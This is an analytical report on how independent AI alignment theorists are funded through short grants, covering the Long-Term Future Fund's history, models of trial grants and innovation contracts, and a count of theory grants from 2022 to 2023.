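# Independent alignment theorists on short grants: who can do the work, and how deep it goes

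## Who independent alignment theorists are and how they have been paid

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing goals into them directly. Good behaviour in training does not show which goals a system has learned, because two systems with different goals can act alike until they meet a situation that training did not cover. Developers can notice the error in a weak system and retrain it, but they might notice too late if the system is more capable than its overseers. Some researchers therefore want a mathematical account of such systems before anyone builds one.

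Alignment theory is alignment research that relies more on mathematics and conceptual analysis than on experiments with existing models. Some alignment theorists have no employer and live on grants, usually for a year or less. The grants come from small funds and platforms that give out tens of thousands of dollars at a time, often to individuals.

### What alignment theory tries to prove or define

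*Theory*, a page in an online review of technical AI safety research, lists nine branches. In one, researchers try to prove that a safety procedure, given enough data and training time, will guarantee some property of the finished system. In another, they ask how to stop an aligned system from modifying itself into an unaligned one. Agent foundations, the branch that comes up most often below, studies what agents, goals and world models are in mathematical terms. Some theory is closer to present-day machine learning. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for work on which training methods make a model more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively.

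Many of these problems have no agreed test for when they are solved. Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group, observes in *Our research agenda* that the case for danger from advanced AI rests on conceptual arguments, and is betting that mathematicians can turn many of them into theorems. The group concedes that its problems have no well-defined success criteria, because part of the work is finding definitions that other researchers will accept.

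Altair (2023), working alone, suggested in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that a process able to steer events successfully in many different worlds would have to build a model of the world it was in, and asked how to prove this. Four researchers employed by Google DeepMind later proved something close to it in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

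Their world is a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A goal is an ordered list of sub-goals ("reach this state at some point, then be in that one a step later"), or a choice among several such lists, and the length n of the longest list is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. From the choices of such an agent one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

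|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof estimates the probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* from the agent's choices alone, without looking inside the agent. The agent is given a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can make one opening move and then, over N tries of *a* in *s*, land in *s′* at most k times, or it can make a different opening move and land there more than k times. The opening move commits the agent to one of these alternatives, and a competent agent will tend to choose the likelier one. When this is repeated with larger and larger k, the value of k at which the agent changes its opening move, divided by N, is close to P.

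For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) at goals up to depth 101, the formula limits the error in estimating a transition probability of one half to 0.1. At depth 10,001, the limit is 0.01. So even a mediocre agent must have an accurate world model if it can handle long plans. Richens and colleagues also showed that the agent must look further than one step ahead, because an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state yields no useful bound on the probabilities. They think the result could be useful for safety, because someone who has an agent's world model can better predict what the agent will do.

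The theorem does not quite settle Altair's question, because he asked about many worlds and it concerns many goals in one world. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For randomising agents, the result requires a stricter standard of competence (δ below one half) and gives a worse estimate. Cifuentes did this work at Dovetail with money from ARIA, a British government research agency.

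Work of this kind involves few or no experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, described his days as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He compared the field to the early theory of computation, which came before the machines. A commenter from outside AI safety replied that without experiments, nobody can tell a framework that fits real agents from one that is only self-consistent, and that people remember the few elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader pointed to Turing machines and information theory as cases where theory came first. With no experiment to report and no agreed test of success, a funder has little evidence for judging the work after six months.

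### What "independent" means

An independent researcher does research full-time or nearly so, without being employed by a university, company or institute. The best-known description of this way of working is Wentworth (2021), *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant about a year later. When he wrote the piece, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He used "independent" to mean first that the researcher is self-employed, and more broadly that they decide which problems matter and have no template to follow. He distinguished these researchers from people who are self-employed on paper but work under a mentor or on an organization's programme.

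Altair described a more solitary arrangement and sounded less secure. He had worked independently since the beginning of 2022, without advisors or teammates, and compared his stage to the start of a PhD. He estimated that his mathematics was at the level of someone halfway through the first semester of graduate school, and he was teaching himself the rest as problems required it. He had no outside commitments to any task, so he dropped a line of work as soon as he judged it worthless.

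Researchers typically receive the money as a stipend, a fixed sum for living costs during the grant, without the benefits and legal protections of a salary. If a funder can give only to registered charities, the researcher also needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant and passes it on to a person or project without charitable status.

Most of Wentworth's output went straight onto LessWrong, a discussion forum, and its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Posts there partly take the place of the journal papers and university affiliation that researchers rely on elsewhere. Wentworth relayed a rough model of how applicants got money for alignment research, which came from Oliver Habryka, a manager at the fund that then paid many independents. Some got it by writing an application that clearly showed they understood the problem, which was rare, and some through a reference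 from a person the managers trusted. Wentworth thought the most likely route for a newcomer was a body of public writing, and once that existed, the application itself took about a day. The forums are still in use. LessWrong's index of posts on *agent foundations* has entries from as late as August 2026, though some, such as Vanessa Kosoy's from April 2026, only link to a paper elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have a good count of independent alignment theorists. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published output. Its table lists eight people in agent-foundations groups that are still active: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. It also lists ten people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the largest such group, but gives 2024 as the year its technical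 work ended. The table covers organizations and includes lone researchers only in exceptional cases. The boundary between independents and organizations also shifts, since Altair went on to run Dovetail's research fellowship with Alfred Harwood. Eight is therefore a minimum for agent foundations, and the number of independents may or may not be several times larger.

### The funders

In 2021 Wentworth called the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) the best grantmaker he knew of for this kind of work.

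The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money through the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects, each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how far, and donors who want the same project split its cost. Manifund is a platform where anyone can post a project and ask for money. An LTFF manager wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that Manifund has two drawbacks: no one with money is obliged to look at a given proposal, and everything an applicant writes is public. The manager is an interested party, since LTFF is also a funder, but both features follow from the platform's open design.

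Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, operates on a much larger scale. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that its early AI funding went mainly to training programmes and young research centres. One example was a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, now a large research training programme. A theorist working alone could benefit from such a programme without being the kind of recipient the funder had in mind.

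### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF's first grant went to an organization rather than an individual. In *Introducing the EA Funds*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) proposed four funds whose managers would choose recipients for donors, and picked Nick Beckstead to manage the one for the long-run future. A trial version opened at the end of February 2017. Three weeks later, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout report, it gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organization that provided support services to researchers. This was still the fund's only grant in mid-December, as a critic complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018).

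By 2021 the fund had three regular managers and a rota of guests. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report listed among its highlights a $35,000 grant to Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that different minds looking at the same world will settle on much the same concepts. The fund was short of money that spring and had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. Later that year, by Wentworth's account, it was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. In 2023, unsure of its future income, it put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants it had judged good enough to fund, a change that someone planning several years of theory in 2021 could hardly have foreseen. In the discussion under *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one person who had applied at the end of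 April had heard nothing and did not know what the silence meant.

Over its lifetime, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of roughly $42,000 each. Those totals include grants for policy, field-building and risks other than AI, so they do not show how much went to alignment theorists.

The managers announced the fund's closure in August 2026. One manager gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) and warned that colleagues might weigh them differently. Other funders had set up large programmes for the kinds of project that few had supported in 2017. The managers also had other work that felt more valuable. Processing small grants takes full-time staff, but the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organizations, because the writer thought full-time grantmakers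 tend to lose touch with the work they judge.

The last reason was that CEA, which housed the fund, bore the legal risk of its grants. Some of the grants the writer most wanted to make took a disproportionate share of staff time, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Over time, the writer had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. This is first-hand testimony that paying a person is more trouble for a charity than paying an organization, but it does not show that grants to individuals caused the fund to close. Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, the writer presented the decision as a matter of preference, and CEA's new Transformative AI Fund still accepts individual applicants.

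### Deep and shallow work

"Deep" work here means research that takes more than about a year of sustained effort to produce a result others can check. "Shallow" work can start and finish within one short grant. Both terms refer to how long the work takes, not how valuable it is.

Altair's agenda is clearly deep work. He expected even incremental results to take "on the order of years", with something fit for a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, by the end of the sixth. Long projects can also end with no results. Cifuentes's paper looks shallow if depth is measured by time. He joined Dovetail's fellowship in November 2025 and dated the paper 4 February 2026, and it strengthens a real theorem. He could work that fast partly because Richens and colleagues had already supplied the definitions and the main proof idea.

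Short grants can in principle support deep work, because a researcher can hold several in a row if each renewal (a further grant for the same line of work) comes through in time. Whether researchers plan on that basis, and whether funders reward them for it, are empirical questions.

Two questions therefore need evidence. Does living on short grants select for particular kinds of researcher by affecting who can afford to start and stay? And does it push researchers towards problems they can finish before the money runs out, at the expense of problems that take years?

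## The arguments for and against short grants

### Why funders kept grants short

The LTFF used short grants largely to find out whether a person could do the work. In the fund's later years, one of its guest managers told prospective applicants that the fund was often keen to give people about six months of funding to try alignment research, and could keep funding those who did well. The usual rate was about 70% of what the person would earn in industry. The manager said the discount was meant to prevent grift, since full pay might attract people who only wanted the money.

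The rate varied. Someone who could earn $300,000 in industry would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it or more. Managers also considered living costs and whether the applicant had a family. After a successful first grant they sometimes paid the market rate, but 70% remained the norm. A discount like this puts off people who care mostly about money, but also people who care about the work and have children or a mortgage. Exceptions for need only help those who apply anyway.

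In the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) public Q&A that December, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, gave a different reason. He said employers avoid risky hires because firing people hurts morale and supervising people on probation takes time. A promising but unpredictable researcher may therefore not get a job, and a grant for independent research gives them work to show employers. Gleave estimated that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. He saw grants to individuals partly as a stopgap until the organizations caught up, which he guessed would take three to seven years.

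On this view, most grants to individuals should end with the person taking a job. Gleave doubted that many people do great work alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant before funding independent work for long. He also said that the bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants. The fund deliberately backed projects that would probably fail, and it did not want to renew grants for projects that had clearly failed.

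Other managers were keener on long-term independence. Oliver Habryka thought that much of the intellectual work suited people applying for money for themselves or a small team, and some managers distrusted the incentives in academia. But Habryka worried that grantees had no lasting source of income, and said the fund had no great solution. The fund's budget was part of the problem, since supporting three organizations at $500,000 a year each would have used up almost all of it.

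In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth argued that alignment in 2021 had no paradigm, meaning no shared set of problems, methods and standards, and that the existing approaches were not enough. He thought the field needed people who could come up with their own strategies and had no commitment to those of senior researchers. He compared the field to optics before Newton, quoting the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose fairly freely which experiments to rely on.

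Wentworth thinks academia teaches researchers to invent stories about how their work will help the world, because nobody checks them. The LTFF's short application, with an answer in about a month, spared him from doing this. But he admitted that a researcher without a paradigm has to spend a lot of effort explaining their approach to others, partly to get paid.

Wentworth's argument is a good one for independence and light applications, but it has little bearing on how long a grant should last. A five-year grant with a one-day application would protect the same freedom, and the researcher would have to justify the work less often. The argument does count against long grants if funders will only make them after an academic-style review.

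### Trying people out

The argument for trial grants has a standard mathematical form, the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and can learn about each one only by playing it. A gambler who stays with the machine that looks best so far might never find a better one, but one who keeps trying new machines never uses what they have learned. A funder faces the same problem with applicants, where making a grant corresponds to playing a machine.

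In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one of the fund's managers wrote that the main benefit of many borderline grants came from the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, more than from the work the first grant paid for. The manager guessed that a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much as a researcher who only just merited funding, and a rare few a hundred times as much. If people differ by that much, finding the best ones matters far more than what a typical grantee produces in six months.

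At $60,000 a year, a funder with $300,000 can pay for one five-year stipend or ten six-month trials. Suppose one applicant in ten is exceptional and nobody can tell which from the applications. The five-year stipend then has a 0.1 probability of going to one. With ten trials, the chance of finding at least one exceptional person is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

But ten trials use up the money and leave nothing to keep the person they found. Counted in years of exceptional work, the two plans are equal on average: 0.1 × 5 years for the stipend and 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 years for the trials, which is half a year either way. Trials pay off only through what the funder does next. A funder could run five trials for $150,000 and hold back the other $150,000 to give an exceptional person a further two and a half years. The average is then

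5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + (1 − 0.9⁵) × 2.5 ≈ 1.27 years,

about two and a half times as much as the blind five-year stipend.

This assumes that six months is long enough to recognize an exceptional researcher. If the funder learns nothing from the trials, it picks one of the five at random and the average falls back to half a year. The assumption is doubtful for alignment theory, since Altair expected even incremental results to take years. After six months, a funder might be able to tell that someone thinks clearly, but probably not that their agenda will work.

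If a funder can spot the one exceptional applicant at the start, the single stipend is the better choice, because it funds five years of that person's work instead of the three funded by the plan with five trials.

Talent seems to have become easier to identify. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it was making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers and more to people who already had some training. Its main example was MATS, where usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the fund. MATS participants have worked with a mentor and often have a first paper, so by the logic of the bandit problem, they have less need of a trial and are safer choices for longer grants.

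The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still relies on much the same reasoning. EA Funds, which runs these funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched it in August 2026, expecting most grants to return little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest. EA Funds had founders of new organizations particularly in mind. It also warned that applicants who cannot get money in time might choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job.

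In the pure bandit problem, being able to stop never hurts the funder, so a string of six-month grants, renewed for as long as the person does well, would always match or beat a five-year stipend. The case for longer grants therefore has to rest on the fact that researchers, unlike slot machines, react to the terms of the grant. If grants are short, they can leave or pick safer problems.

### People who leave

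Adam Shimi, who was living on a grant himself, thought first grants were quite easy to get and the trouble came afterwards. A researcher with money for a year or two either looked for a job at one of the big labs or had no clear plan. A researcher might be able to win a grant every year for ten years, but nobody knew, and Shimi found the prospect very stressful.

He also thought it was a mistake to fund projects when few projects need a given set of skills and the skills take years to build. Under a project grant, the researcher is expected to leave their career for a year, do the project and go back. But a newcomer would probably need at least a year of study before being good enough to start, so a one-year project would take at least two years, by which time their old career may be closed to them. Gleave's point about having work to show employers only partly answers this, because a portfolio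 of alignment theory may help someone get a job in AI safety but is less likely to help them return to what they did before.

Shimi compared independent researchers who want to build up the field to the driver in the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A stranger stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. Once there, the stranger no longer needs the driver and has no reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this will not offer the lift. In Shimi's version, the stranger is the alignment community, which needs the researcher's help now but will have little incentive to pay after receiving it.

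Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, was more concerned with people who had already proved themselves. In 2023 he observed that individuals usually got about 12 months of funding at a time, however capable they were, and suggested grants of two to five years. People value job security highly, especially as they get older or have children. He suspected grantmakers overlook this because most of them have steady jobs. He also thought providing a stable income might often cost a funder less than higher pay or a better office, because some grantees reapply every year and are never refused.

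A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a funder guarantees someone $60,000 a year for three years, and each year there is a 5% chance of the work going badly enough that the funder would have refused to renew. On average, the funder would regret spending 0.05 × $60,000 in the second year and 0.0975 × $60,000 in the third, which comes to about $8,900, or 5% of the total. If the yearly chance is 20%, the figure is $33,600, or 19%. A guarantee therefore costs the funder much less for someone with a long record of renewals than for a newcomer. If the experienced researcher would give up more than 5% of their pay for the security, both sides gain.

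One critic replied that job security has hidden drawbacks. A funder who promises $300,000 to one senior researcher over three years cannot spend that money on better newcomers in the second and third years. Funds such as the LTFF and Manifund also typically raised money to spend within about a year, and donors complained if the funds held it longer. The critic preferred monthly grants that continue by default, and someone else suggested long grants that either side could end with notice. Both proposals would make a grant more like a job, in which the income continues unless someone decides to end it, rather than stopping unless someone decides to renew it.

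Another participant in the discussion worried about researchers whose best ideas are hard to explain. If a funder wants projects in the top 10% for both impact and ease of explanation, and the two qualities are unrelated, only 1% of projects pass. The participant conceded that they may well be related. If they are not, every renewal gives the funder another chance to drop a good researcher who explains things badly.

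### Projects that break off

Even researchers who want to stay can lose their funding partway through a project. Suppose each renewal has a 0.8 probability of being approved. On yearly grants, a three-year project needs two renewals, so the probability that it is funded to the end is 0.8² = 0.64. On six-month grants it needs five, and the probability falls to 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Altair's six-year agenda would need five renewals on yearly grants and eleven on six-month grants.

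| Chance of each renewal | Three years, yearly grants | Three years, six-month grants | Six years, yearly grants | Six years, six-month grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

When renewal is nearly certain, the length of a grant has little effect on whether a researcher can keep working. But a researcher who doesn't know how likely renewal is might still leave or plan for only one year at a time.

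The 0.8 row is probably somewhat unfair to six-month grants. A funder who approved of the work six months ago may renew more readily than one who last looked a year ago, and a researcher refused by one funder can try another. Each six-month renewal would need to succeed with probability 0.91 to give a three-year project the same 0.64 chance. If the funder refuses only bad projects, a low survival rate means the trials are working. The calculation counts against short grants to the extent that funders refuse good projects by mistake or for lack of money.

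Slow decisions add to the problems with short grants. Zhang said in September 2023 that the LTFF took about a month to respond in the median case and two months on average. A researcher on a six-month grant who allows two months for the decision has to apply for the next grant after four months, with whatever work they have done by then.

### Problems that researchers avoid

Needing a renewal may also affect which problem a researcher chooses. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out how to pay someone to try new methods when the payer can see only the results. Manso had mainly company managers in mind, but the model is general, and he gave academic tenure as one application.

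There are two periods, and in each the researcher either succeeds or fails. A conventional method succeeds with a known probability p₁. A new method succeeds with an unknown probability p₂. At first it looks worse than the conventional one, but a single success is enough to make it look better:

E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success],

where E[p₂] is the researcher's initial estimate of p₂, and E[p₂ | success] is the estimate after one success. "Exploring" means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works and going back to the conventional one if it fails. Leaving pay aside, exploring produces at least as many successes on average as sticking to the conventional method when

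E[p₂] ≥ p₁ / (1 + E[p₂ | success] − p₁).

For example, suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be worthless or to work 80% of the time. The new method's estimated chance of success is 0.4 at first and 0.8 after a success. Using the conventional method for two periods gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, and switching to the conventional one if it fails, gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02, which is slightly better.

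Now suppose the funder stops paying anyone who fails in the first period. The conventional method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes and exploring gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible should now choose the conventional method, although neither method has changed. With a single non-renewable grant, the gap is wider, at 0.5 to 0.4.

Manso then asked which contract would get the researcher to explore at the lowest cost, given that they could also do the conventional work or slack off. The best contract pays nothing for a success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success that follows a failure. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even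 pay for the first failure, because failing is then better evidence of having explored than succeeding twice. Ederer and Manso later found support for the main result in a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*

A funder who can commit to only one period at a time cannot offer this contract. Paying for success in the first period encourages researchers to use the conventional method, and paying for failure encourages them to do nothing. Manso proved that if the new method demands enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the researcher to try it. If it demands less, short contracts can work, but they cost the funder more than one long contract. For conventional work, short contracts do as well as a long one. As in Shimi's hitchhiker story, the researcher has to take a risk now for a reward that nobody has committed to paying.

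Short grants can still make sense under Manso's model, because the threat of losing funding also discourages slacking. Whether the threat does more good or harm depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to slack or to be too cautious. The LTFF's concern about grift suggests that its managers feared slacking more. Theorists who took a pay cut to follow their own ideas may not be very tempted by either. The model also allows for people who find conventional work more of a burden than new work, and for them short contracts may do little harm.

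The LTFF expected many of its grants to fail, and EA Funds calls its successor "tolerant of failure". But this tolerance applies across a portfolio, where one grantee's success makes up for another's failure. In Manso's model, the funder must let the person who failed try again and must reward them for a later success. A higher bar for renewals than for first grants makes that second chance harder to get.

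Manso also found that when the funder can judge results better than the researcher can, the researcher needs timely feedback to know whether to change method. The LTFF's managers had little time to give it. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that they generally worked three to ten hours a week.

The model fits alignment theory worst in assuming that every period ends in a visible success or failure. One year into a six-year agenda, a theorist may have neither, and a cautious funder could easily mistake that for failure. Manso notes that if the funder has some signal of what the researcher actually did, the best contract also rewards that. Regular posts on LessWrong could serve as such a signal, though they take time to write.

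### What each argument predicts

All of these arguments are compatible with many people leaving after one or two grants, but they differ on who leaves and what the rest finish.

| Argument | Who stays | What gets finished |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reveal talent | The strongest researchers, while those who leave have weaker records | Many small first projects, and a few large ones by people with repeated renewals |
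| Low pay deters grift | People who care about the work, but also people with savings or few dependants | No clear prediction |
| Wentworth: the field needs people free of academic demands | People with their own agendas and unusual backgrounds | New definitions and approaches that nobody would have supported elsewhere |
| Shimi: project grants ignore careers | Few people beyond a year or two, with many leaving for the big labs | Projects that need little study beforehand |
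| Carey: insecurity drives people out | Younger people without families, while some good researchers leave without ever being refused | Work that people can plan one year at a time |
| Renewals favour what is easy to explain | People who can explain their plans well | Projects whose value a funder can see early |
| Manso: short contracts discourage exploration | People whose first grant led to a visible success | Extensions of known results, except by people who prefer new methods anyway |

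The clearest conflict is between the first prediction and Carey's. If trials work as the managers hoped, the people who leave should have done weaker work than those who stay, but if Carey is right, some of the people who leave will have good records and will have had every grant renewed.

The predictions about finished work are harder to test, because researchers may avoid hard problems whoever pays them. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes newcomers as tending towards easy things and away from hard ones. If salaried newcomers do this as much as those on grants, short grants are probably not the main cause.

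## What the public grant records show

Grant records offer a partial check on these predictions, because they list who received money, how much, and often for how long.

### Nineteen theory grants

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains the LTFF's most useful grant list. The list covers January 2022 to April 2023 and has about 260 entries, most of which give only a recipient, a sum, a month and a one-line description.

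The figures below count a grant as going to independent theorists if it meets two conditions. The grant must have gone to one person or a few people, rather than to an organization, an event, a training programme or a university degree. Its description must also mention agent foundations or one of its subjects (such as agency, optimization or decision theory), mention a mathematical approach to alignment, or describe the work as formal or theoretical. Grants to study these subjects count as well as grants for research.

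Nineteen grants qualify, totaling about $720,000, or 6% of the money the fund paid out in those 16 months. The median grant was $24,000. The mean was about $38,000, almost the same as the mean of about $37,000 for all the fund's grants.

Fifteen of the 19 grant descriptions include a length, and the median is six months. Twelve of the 15 grants were for six months or less, one was for nine months part-time, and two were for a year or more. Converted to yearly amounts per person, the 15 grants have a median of $60,000 and range from $12,000 to $180,000.

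| Date | Sum | Stated length | Per person per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $4,400 | None | – | Studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning, before joining MATS |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | 1 year | $180,000 | Applications of natural abstraction |
| November 2022 | $24,000 | 6 months | $48,000 | Turning notions such as goals and abilities into concepts that apply to computational systems |
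| January 2023 | $72,560 | 6 months, two people | $72,560 | Formal definitions of modularity in neural networks |
| February 2023 | $8,000 | None | – | A framework for optimization |
| March 2023 | $24,000 | 3 months | $96,000 | Agent foundations, continuing a MATS project |
| April 2023 | $6,000 | 6 months | $12,000 | Study and research, tentatively in agent foundations, and starting a local group |
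| April 2023 | $100,000 | 2 years | $50,000 | The learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn |

Classifying grants from one-line descriptions takes judgement. A looser rule would add nine grants, on subjects such as value learning, corrigibility (roughly, how to design a system that lets people correct it) and shard theory (an account of how rewards in training shape a system's values). The median grant would then be about $29,000, and the median length would still be six months.

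The yearly amounts were worth less than salaries of the same size. Oliver Habryka wrote in the same report that self-employed people should get roughly 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay. By that measure, the median of $60,000 was worth a salary of between $43,000 and $50,000. The person who received $6,000 lived in Argentina, where $1,000 a month bought much more than it would in London or San Francisco. Even so, a grant of that size suits someone with low costs or another source of income, and the list does not show which applied.

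Grants from other years were of similar size. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, four of the 27 grants were for mathematical alignment work, at $60,000, $35,000, $30,000 and $3,273. In October 2019 the fund gave $30,000 for full-time research, and in January 2024 it gave a small group $60,000 for six months.

### Who got more time

The list shows no sign that funders give theorists more time, even though theory often takes longer than experimental work to produce something others can check. The median length is six months both for the 15 theory grants and for the about 50 other grants to individuals for technical AI safety research or study that state a length. Two of the theory grants ran for a year or more, compared with about 30% of the others.

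That gap is weak evidence that theorists got less time. If each theory grant had a 30% chance of lasting a year or more, a set of 15 would include two or fewer that long about one time in eight. Under the looser rule, the gap narrows to 23% for theory and 28% for the rest. The fund seems to have used six months as a standard trial for all subjects. Six of the 19 theory grant descriptions mention learning, testing fit or a place at MATS.

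The two longer grants went to established researchers, as the trial argument would predict. The fund gave Wentworth $35,000 in 2021, and four of its six managers gave that grant the highest possible score, while a fifth gave a lower one. His next grant on the list, one of the two longer ones, was for $180,000 but still lasted only a year. This fits Ryan Carey's point about researchers who had already proved themselves.

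The two-year grant of $100,000 went to Vanessa Kosoy for the learning-theoretic agenda. It covered half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied mainly on positive references and comments of hers he had seen online. He guessed that the work would mostly help by exposing mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works.

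Funders can support work that is hard to explain. Kosoy's grant, the longest in the count, went to work that its evaluator did not follow in detail. But newcomers usually lack the references from trusted people that an established researcher has, so most applicants still have difficulty getting such work funded.

### Second grants

No named person received two of the 19 grants. Under the looser rule, one researcher received two, eight months apart, for projects on modularity. But the list covers only sixteen months, which is a short time to see renewals, and a six-month grant made in early 2023 had not yet run out when the list ended.

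Earlier grants give a somewhat better picture. Wentworth, Kosoy and Alexander Turner, a researcher who tried to formalize when AI systems would seek power, each received at least two theory grants from the fund between 2020 and 2023. These are minimum counts because they exclude anonymous recipients and any grants in reports from other periods.

Turner's funding changed the most. He received $30,000 in 2020 for the work on power-seeking, another $30,000 in 2021 to formalize the problem of side effects, and a $31,500 supplement to a research fellowship in 2022. In April 2023 the fund approved a full year's stipend of $220,000. By then he was working on shard theory and the inner workings of trained models, so his largest grant supported different work from the mathematics that had brought him his first ones.

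Habryka disagreed quite strongly with most of the directions Turner had chosen, but thought the grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within those directions, and Habryka found it more valuable to reward work that showed he was partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. He regretted the formal, academic presentation of the power-seeking theorems because it had led people to overestimate what the theorems proved. Funding people on this basis gives researchers room to change problems, which somewhat weakens the worry that renewals tie them to safe extensions of earlier work.

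In other cases, the managers saw independent research as a step toward a job. The $60,000 grant in 2021 went to Adam Shimi, the critic of project grants quoted earlier, for a year of research that included formalizing what it means for a system to have goals. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, was generally wary of long-term independent work. He made an exception because Shimi had a PhD, had a mentor who gave him about an hour a week, and wanted to join an organization but was struggling to find a position during the pandemic.

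Thomas Larsen, another manager, took a similar view in 2023. He encouraged a grantee who studied trained models to apply to AI safety organizations, because he thought people generally get more done there than alone. Jobs were scarce, so he supported independent work as the next best option. A six- or twelve-month grant may have been the right length for such people, because neither the grantee nor the funder hoped for a second one.

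### Acceptance, speed and money

In 2021 the LTFF stopped deciding grants in fixed rounds and began taking applications at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Applications then rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Its median response time was 29 days. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those it fully evaluated. These percentages imply that it rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation (a "desk rejection"). The fund no longer takes applications, and EA Funds announces its end in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

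The acceptance rate is an average over a period in which the standard changed. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because there was less money for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Four of the six-month theory grants date from September to November 2022, so they would have run out around the spring of 2023. A grantee who applied for renewal then could have been refused even if their work was as good as before.

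The fund could not afford to promise anyone several years of income. Its reserves on 3 July 2023 were $992,870, roughly what it had spent each month that spring. About 45% of its money in 2022 had come from one donor, Open Philanthropy, and it was trying to depend less on that donor. Replacing the 19 theory grants with three-year stipends of $60,000 a year would have cost $3.4 million, nearly five times the cost of the grants and more than three times those reserves.

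The managers did want to try people out, but with one month of reserves in the fund, they would have had to keep most commitments short even if they had wanted to back long projects. The short grants therefore may not reflect a judgement that theory is best done in six months.

### Where an individual can apply now

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, launched a platform in 2026 that brings donors, evaluators and applicants together. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, donors can follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust, split the cost of a project with other donors, and leave at any time. Individuals can apply without a charity's backing. The platform has now decided its first round of grants, for which Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the LTFF. The expected total covers both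 organizations and individuals, and many subjects besides theory, so only a grant-by-grant count like the one above can show how theorists fared.

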